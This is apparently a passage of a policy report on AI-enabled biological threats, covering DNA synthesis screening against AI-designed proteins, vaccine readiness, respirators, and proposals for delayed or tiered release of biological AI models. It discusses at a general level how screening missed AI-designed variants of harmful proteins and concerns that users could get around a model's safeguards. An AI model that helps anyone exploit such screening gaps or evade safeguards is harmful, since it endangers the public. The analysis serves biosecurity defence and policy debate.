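*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing screening software could not reliably recognise some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. The Microsoft-led team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the software (Horvitz, *The Paraphrase Project*). The team kept the weakness confidential during ten months of work and sent a fix to synthesis companies worldwide before *Science* published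 the study on 2 October 2025 (Microsoft, *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*).

The fix needed no clinical trial or factory, and fairly few companies had to install it, so ten months was enough to go from discovering the weakness to having a working defence. A vaccine developer might spend that long on early trials alone.

However, the researchers used open-source design tools that anyone could already download, so they had no head start in the strict sense of getting access to AI before attackers did. Their lead came from finding the weakness first and keeping it secret. An attacker could have found it independently, and the researchers could not be certain that none had.

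An AI company could give defenders a head start by letting screening providers test their software against a new design model before the model's release. Even a few months might be enough to find and fix a weakness, so screening fits the likely length of a head start much better than vaccine development does. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme already accepts developers of screening tools.

After the 2025 fix, the software caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. It compares orders with known threats, so it is less useful against a harmful protein that resembles nothing on record. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them*, see this as a fundamental flaw in screening, because scientists can't reliably tell from a sequence alone whether a new protein is dangerous. The *Science* study, which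 came out after they wrote, partly answers their objection by showing that the software can recognise many altered versions of known threats. The objection still holds for entirely new proteins, although these are also harder for an attacker to make work.

Feldman and Feldman also point to benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA without placing an order. Manufacturers could build screening into these machines but would have to keep it up to date. Not all synthesis companies screen to the same standard, partly because governments list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, not by genetic sequence, so companies have to decide for themselves which sequences to flag. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a consortium, formed in 2025, that is compiling a shared list. Common rules would take longer than a software update because many governments would have to adopt and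 enforce them.

### Preparing vaccines for whole viral families

In the viral family approach, a developer picks one or two members of a family as prototypes and tests vaccines against them in people. When a relative causes an outbreak, much of the slow work is already complete:

| Task | Before the outbreak | After the new virus appears |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Find the best target and a stable form of it in related viruses | Insert the new virus's version |
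| Safety and dose | Run Phase 1 and 2 trials of the prototype | Run a smaller trial of the new version |
| Manufacturing | Set up a production line and make practice batches | Make a new seed stock and start production |
| Efficacy | Agree on trial plans and look for immune markers of protection | Run the trial, or follow the first people vaccinated |

Before an outbreak, researchers can spend two years choosing the right dose for a prototype because nobody needs its protection yet, but during an outbreak even a two-month delay is serious. What researchers learn from one virus family can also help with another. Scientists working on RSV learned how to hold a viral protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, and they later applied the idea to MERS and COVID-19 vaccines.

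A reserve of finished doses can save still more time. When Sudan virus caused an outbreak in Uganda in September 2022, developers had candidate vaccines but no doses ready for a trial. The first doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, when the last known patient had left hospital. When the virus returned in January 2025, Uganda had doses in storage and researchers had prepared a trial plan. According to WHO, researchers began vaccinating contacts four days after the declaration.

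In the Bundibugyo outbreak, by contrast, the first efficacy trial took more than five months to begin. This suggests that having doses and an agreed plan ready can save months, even without better vaccine design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 2025 outbreak began in Uganda's capital rather than a conflict zone, and researchers had a vaccine made for the right virus species. The 2025 outbreak also caused only 14 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

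CEPI has taken the same approach to Rift Valley fever, which mosquitoes spread among livestock and people. It supports a reserve of a vaccine that regulators have not yet licensed, so that researchers can start a trial as soon as an outbreak occurs. The Serum Institute of India's 2025 production run of this vaccine was probably also good practice for making the Bundibugyo vaccine, which uses the same platform. A reserve needs regular spending because doses expire and need repeated testing to confirm that they still work.

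Feldman and Feldman want the United States to extend this readiness to factories by stocking ingredients and signing contracts that let plants switch to emergency production within days. But paying for a standby factory doesn't guarantee that it will work. From 2012, the US government paid Emergent BioSolutions to keep emergency capacity in Baltimore. When the plant began making COVID-19 vaccines, it lost material for almost 400 million doses to contamination and other quality problems. The Serum Institute's line was more reliable, probably because its staff used it regularly.

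A full vaccine library would be expensive and slow to build. CEPI researchers estimated in 2018 that taking at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through early Phase 2 trials would cost at least $2.8 billion. AI could help defenders choose better prototypes, but a head start of four to ten months is too short to complete the trials.

The approach can also fail when a new virus differs too much from its relatives. Nobody knew whether Ervebo would work against Bundibugyo. Immunity to a close relative can also be harmful. Dengue has four types, and in 2017 the maker of the first licensed dengue vaccine warned that the shot could raise the risk of severe disease in people who had never had dengue. Some safety trials therefore have to wait until the new virus appears. An attacker could also choose a virus from a family that nobody has prepared for.

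### Respirators, cleaner air and ultraviolet light

Respirators, ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. They do much less against diseases that spread through water, insects or body fluids.

If these defences are in use from the start, they slow the outbreak even before doctors notice it. In the earlier example of a COVID-like virus, each infected person infects 2.5 others. If cleaner air and respirators prevented 40% of transmission, that number would fall to 1.5 and infections would double about every 11.5 days. By day 120, when a 100-day vaccine might be ready, one infection would have become about 1,400 instead of 17 million. Preventing more than 60% of transmission would stop the outbreak from growing. Even 40% is ambitious, because people also infect each other at home, where few would wear a respirator.

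The options differ greatly in cost and speed. The costs and times in this table are rough estimates:

| Defence | Cost | Time to put in place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled reusable respirators | About $30 each | Up to two years to buy, then days or weeks to hand out | Strong in laboratories, mixed in trials with people |
| Portable air filters | About $100–500 a room | Weeks or months | Clear reduction in particles, few trials on infections |
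| Better building ventilation | Often thousands of dollars a room | Years | Mostly observational |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a room | Years for wide use | Strong in test rooms, weak for infections |

### Stockpiling respirators

An N95 respirator, the standard disposable type in the United States, filters out at least 95% of test particles. Reusable rubber respirators filter at least as well with suitable cartridges, and a worker can use the same one for months. Buying a reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers at $30 apiece would cost about $1.5 billion, plus the cost of replacement filters, storage and training.

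Waiting until an outbreak to buy N95 respirators is risky. In March 2020 the US health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion of them in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1% of that. The manufacturer 3M had by then doubled its worldwide production to nearly 100 million a month, but this would have met only a third of the estimated US need even if all of it had gone to the United States.

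Trials in people show smaller effects than the laboratory figures suggest. In a COVID-19 trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, handing out masks and encouraging people to wear them raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical, and more than half of the people still didn't wear one properly. In a trial with 1,009 health workers, the infection rate was 9.3% in the N95 group and 10.5% in the surgical mask group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The workers could also catch the virus outside work, when they weren't wearing either.

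These results are a reason to plan for fitting and training as well as buying respirators. The results may understate the benefit of respirators in a much deadlier outbreak, when people would have a stronger reason to wear them all day.

### Cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces indoor air, while filters remove particles from it. If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the removal rate. Increasing removal from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to six therefore cuts the amount of virus in the air by about two-thirds. The benefit is smaller for someone sitting next to the infected person, because much of the virus they inhale reaches them before the system can remove it.

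In the Italian region of Marche, researchers compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 classrooms, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. Students in the ventilated classrooms had at least a 74% lower risk of infection. The study was not randomised, so the schools may have differed in other ways, but the risk fell further as ventilation increased, which makes a real effect more likely.

Far-ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria in the air, and the outer layers of skin and eyes absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. Far-ultraviolet lamps reduced airborne bacteria by more than 98% within five minutes in a room-sized test chamber, and reduced an airborne mouse virus by 99.8% in a working laboratory room. The lamps produce some ozone, so buildings still need adequate ventilation.

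Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents illness is weaker. A randomised trial in Australian care homes used conventional germicidal ultraviolet light, a different type, and found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure. A secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%. Residents spent much of their time in rooms without the equipment, so the trial didn't measure what full coverage would achieve. Given these results, clean air in one room can't be assumed to protect a whole building.

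### Would early AI access help?

A fair objection is that these defences also take years, and depend far more on money and building work than on AI. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 36,000 schools needed to replace or update their heating, ventilation or cooling systems. The United States also has almost six million commercial buildings. AI might help engineers model airflow or design cheaper lamps and filters, but electricians still have to install the equipment, and there is little evidence so far that AI has shortened this work.

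The objection is right about AI, so clean air is a weak reason to give defenders early access to biological models. The case for clean air itself still holds, because governments can buy respirators or improve ventilation without waiting for a new model, and existing filters still work when attackers have access to AI.

Cleaner air can also reduce ordinary respiratory infections and exposure to wildfire smoke, so building owners have a reason to keep air clean between pandemics. If an outbreak comes before permanent upgrades are finished, people can make a useful air filter from a household fan and standard furnace filters in under an hour, for about $100. A government could therefore begin with respirators for essential workers and portable filters for hospitals, care homes and schools, and upgrade ventilation as buildings are renovated.

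## Should wider release wait until defences are ready?

Waiting makes sense when the missing defence takes months to finish, as the DNA screening update did in 2025. It makes much less sense when the defence takes years, because another developer will probably release a similar model first. Specialists disagree mostly about which tools to restrict, how long to restrict them, and what defenders should do in the meantime. Few want to release everything at once or to withhold every tool until the world is safe.

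### Using a limited window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that attackers will eventually get any AI capability, so defenders should treat their lead as temporary. Toner is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards.

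Toner argues that building the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching what an older model could do gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule for the most advanced models therefore covers a few companies, but a rule for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, covers more developers every year and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner thinks enforcing the second kind of rule would become ineffective and harmful to freedom.

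Toner calls the time before a new AI capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. Defenders could use it to improve DNA screening and disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many strains. Most of this doesn't require AI. Toner supports modest delays before open release because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, since defenders can start work before a capability arrives.

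The buffer may be too short, as Toner concedes, and defenders may fail to use it. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. That August, the US government ended 22 mRNA projects.

### Keeping the riskiest tools and data restricted

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published a plan for lasting restrictions, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The plan sorts tools into four levels of risk. Users would face stricter checks to download a whole model than to send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a copy that the developer runs.

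| Risk level | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, if they also have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they also have a reason to use it |

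API users face lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual activity and keep the safeguards in place. For a level 2 download, an institutional email address might be enough, as it already is for the flu-sequence database GISAID. The best argument for starting with restrictions is that a developer can loosen them later but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

A related proposal, published in *Science* in February 2026, would restrict data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes its five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest, BDL-4, covers data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Approved researchers would analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computing system, without taking a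 copy away. Researchers in England already study health records this way.

Data controls partly avoid Toner's objection. Cheaper computing doesn't help a developer who lacks the data, and new laboratory measurements of dangerous viruses are slow to produce. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left out certain viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues think data controls could make it safer to release models openly. But they acknowledge that some models make predictions about viruses from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences that are already public, restricting new data will achieve much less.

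Vetting has practical problems too. Several people told Carter and Butchello that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend flexible criteria and cheap API access. Restricted release also burdens university laboratories, which develop many of the tools in question. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, reports that those committees reward open code and open models, and that most would give little credit for a restricted release. The laboratory would also have to pay to host the tool for years.

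Identity checks also reveal little about what someone intends to do. Edward You, a former FBI official, helped prepare the 2010 US guidance on screening DNA orders. He recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group preparing it did much less work on customers' intentions than on listing dangerous sequences.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the data restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. That would help with the response, but researchers preparing vaccines against related pathogens before an outbreak would still need permission to use the data.

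### RAND's layered strategy

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy that treats access limits as one barrier among several. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, its nine measures have four aims: manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks.

RAND's best argument is that different attackers call for different barriers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes six attacker profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with AI and biology research close to America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which other governments may be able to deter. Ideologically driven groups are easier to disrupt than to deter.

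RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool warning signs. A strange question to a chatbot and an unusual DNA order might each look harmless but be alarming if they came from the same person.

Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A month later, in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra urged governments to build the layers of defence before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable. The title refers to an August study in *Science* in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

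The strategy's main weakness is that the hardest measures take more than four years, about five times the longest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind. Several would also be less effective if the United States acted alone. RAND considers only catastrophes at least roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19, so some measures may not be worth their cost against smaller attacks.

Deterrence also requires the ability to identify the attacker, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear. Harvard's Belfer Center calls for faster ways to tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the technologies for deterrence and defence are largely available, but nobody has yet combined them into a working system.

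### The case for broad release

There appears to be no detailed argument from 2026 for releasing every biological AI tool openly. The closest is *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* by Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering research. Kaelber expects these tools to produce cures before they cause harm. Kaelber also thinks slowing the development of leading chatbots would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because biologists rely on other kinds of AI to design molecules. OpenAI's general models can now design binding proteins with some help from specialised ones, so that distinction is weakening. Kaelber does not call for unrestricted release, and mainly emphasises being able to fight pandemics of known viruses.

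Bernardi and colleagues give further arguments for openness, although they recommend adaptation alongside restrictions. Blocking virology questions may stop some attackers, but it also hinders students and scientists who want to fight disease. Open models let more people build on them and check them for faults, and they keep a few companies from holding all the power. People doing legitimate research also vastly outnumber attackers, so any restriction mostly burdens them. For example, vaccine researchers waited weeks for permission to use AlphaFold 3 on mpox.

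Small laboratories have more to gain as the tools improve. Kaelber estimates that about one in 1,000 designed binding proteins worked in 2022, compared with half by 2025. In 2022, a laboratory that could afford to test only 20 designs would have had a 2% chance of finding one that worked. It would expect ten working designs at a success rate of one half, and about two at the 11% OpenAI reported for its minibinders.

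But a small laboratory may not need to download the model. Carter and Butchello point out that running one takes computing power and technical skill, so a well-designed API could reach more people than an open release. An API works well for laboratories that only want to use a tool, but less well for those that want to modify it or can't rely on a foreign company to keep the service running.

Wider access could also cause accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories into dangerous work without adequate safety procedures. Governments could reduce that risk by paying for training and inspections, whatever they decide about access.

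### The "Bio Mythos" moment

In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (August 2026), SecureBio asks what would happen if a company developed a model as consequential for biology as Anthropic's Mythos was for cybersecurity. It argues that before such a model exists, governments should build a system for judging it.

The precedent comes from cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's decision. When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them. A similar order for a biology model could cut off vaccine researchers abroad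 during an outbreak.

SecureBio expects the decision to be harder in biology. A cyber model can act directly on computers, so testers can watch it break into one. A biology model helps people with laboratory work to varying degrees, and there may be no single point at which it becomes dangerous. SecureBio wants three things in place first:

1. Independent evaluators get meaningful access to leading models. The government would require tests of models it buys or uses, and developers that submit to testing and fix problems would get some legal protection.
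2. Evaluators use standard tests, so that scores for different models mean the same thing.
3. Developers don't give unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default.

SecureBio runs such evaluations, so it would probably benefit from these policies, but that doesn't make them wrong. A more serious problem is that test scores may not show how much a model helps in a laboratory. SecureBio's own index combines several biology benchmarks into one score, and scores have risen with successive generations of models. Yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than those without it. Evaluators would need regular trials with people, including trained biologists, to know how much practical help a higher score represents.

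### A fixed delay or a list of milestones

A company could hold a model back for a fixed period, say eight months, or until defenders reach agreed milestones. A fixed delay is easy to announce and check, but it ends whether or not anyone has used the time. Milestones tie release to protection, but a company usually can't reach them by itself.

| Possible milestone | Likely time | Achievable with a 4–10 month lead? |
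|---|---|---|
| DNA screening software updated for the new model | About 10 months in 2025 | Only just |
| Respirators stocked for essential workers | Up to 2 years | Only if buying has already begun |
| Sequencing of travellers' samples at 20 airports | 2–3 years | Only if building is well advanced |
| Prototype vaccines through early trials | Several years | Only if most trials are already finished |

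A company does not have to wait until the defence is finished to release the model more widely. If defenders need 18 months and an attacker needs 12 months after release to prepare, the company could release the model six months after defenders start, and they would still finish in time. However, a trained biologist might need much less than 12 months, so a cautious company would wait longer.

A defence that has met a milestone for wider release can also fall short of it later. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that efforts to add more dangerous sequences to screening lists could quickly fall behind. Screening providers would therefore have to repeat their tests for each important new model.

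The most practical approach may be to make release wait only for defences that take months to prepare, mainly screening and safeguard tests. Governments could set separate deadlines for respirators, surveillance and vaccines, which people need whether or not a particular model is released.

### Who would set the milestones?

At present, AI companies mostly decide whether wider release should wait. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. The Belfer Center considers company frameworks useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also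 notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or stopping a deployment.

Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance on observable triggers and an action for each. By the time a father and daughter in Cambodia caught H5N1 in 2023, Panjabi's team had decided that sustained spread between people would signal a pandemic. The team checked hospital data and saw no reason to alert the president.

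For AI, Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. Independent evaluators should then test models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory. Developers should then add watermarks and tracing to design tools.
- AI substantially reduces the practical experience that dangerous work requires. Screening should then expand at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

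The principle is sound, but some of these actions would come too late. Without tracing tools, a DNA supplier might never learn that AI had generated a sequence. Governments should first build ways to detect a trigger, and save more disruptive steps, such as withdrawing a model, for when the trigger occurs.

No single organisation knows enough to decide on release. Independent evaluators can measure what a model does, while public-health agencies know whether screening works or respirators are in stock. One body still needs the legal authority to combine their findings, and SecureBio does not specify which. If a company made the final decision, it would be deciding whether to delay its own revenue.

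### What if the milestones are never met?

A company can't make a legislature buy respirators, so if wider release depended on a stockpile that nobody paid for, a temporary restriction would become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Companies that already had access might welcome this, since it would keep smaller competitors out.

A deadline for a public decision would reduce that risk. If defenders had not met a milestone by then, the responsible body would have to extend the restriction and give its reasons, widen access through a monitored API, or allow full release. It could also drop a milestone that had proved unrealistic.

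### What if another developer releases first?

Once a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, waiting no longer keeps the capability from attackers, but it still inconveniences researchers who aren't approved for early access. The case for waiting is then much weaker, though it doesn't disappear, because the rival's model may be worse at biology than its general test scores suggest. Evaluators should test the rival's model on biology before the company that is waiting changes its plans.

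If developers could automatically match any rival's release, the least careful one would effectively set everyone's release date. An American release rule also would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which make some of the leading open-weight models. Defenders need to decide in advance which purchases to speed up, which screening tests to rerun and which laboratories to warn when a rival releases a model.

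### The factual disagreements

How long a restriction can last depends on which resource is scarce. If computing power is the main barrier, that barrier will shrink as costs fall, as Toner expects. If the main barrier is new experimental data, the controls proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues could last much longer. Researchers could test how much the data matter by training otherwise identical models with and without particular types of data.

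Specialists also disagree about how much AI helps an attacker in practice. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. An earlier RAND experiment found no significant difference, but it used older models. Neither result shows whether participants could carry out their plans.

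There is even less agreement on which side AI speeds up more. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers significantly more, because defenders have to build physical infrastructure, which doesn't improve as fast as software. Kaelber expects cures to come first. Attackers also have physical work to do, and nobody has measured how much time AI saves each side over a whole project.

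The number of people who would attempt an attack is just as uncertain. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* This suggests that very few people with the necessary skills want to use them for harm. It is weaker evidence about people without those skills, some of whom might try if AI made an attack easier. If would-be attackers are extremely rare, long restrictions greatly hinder researchers while reducing risk only slightly. But a single successful attack could kill millions, so even a slight reduction may matter a great deal.
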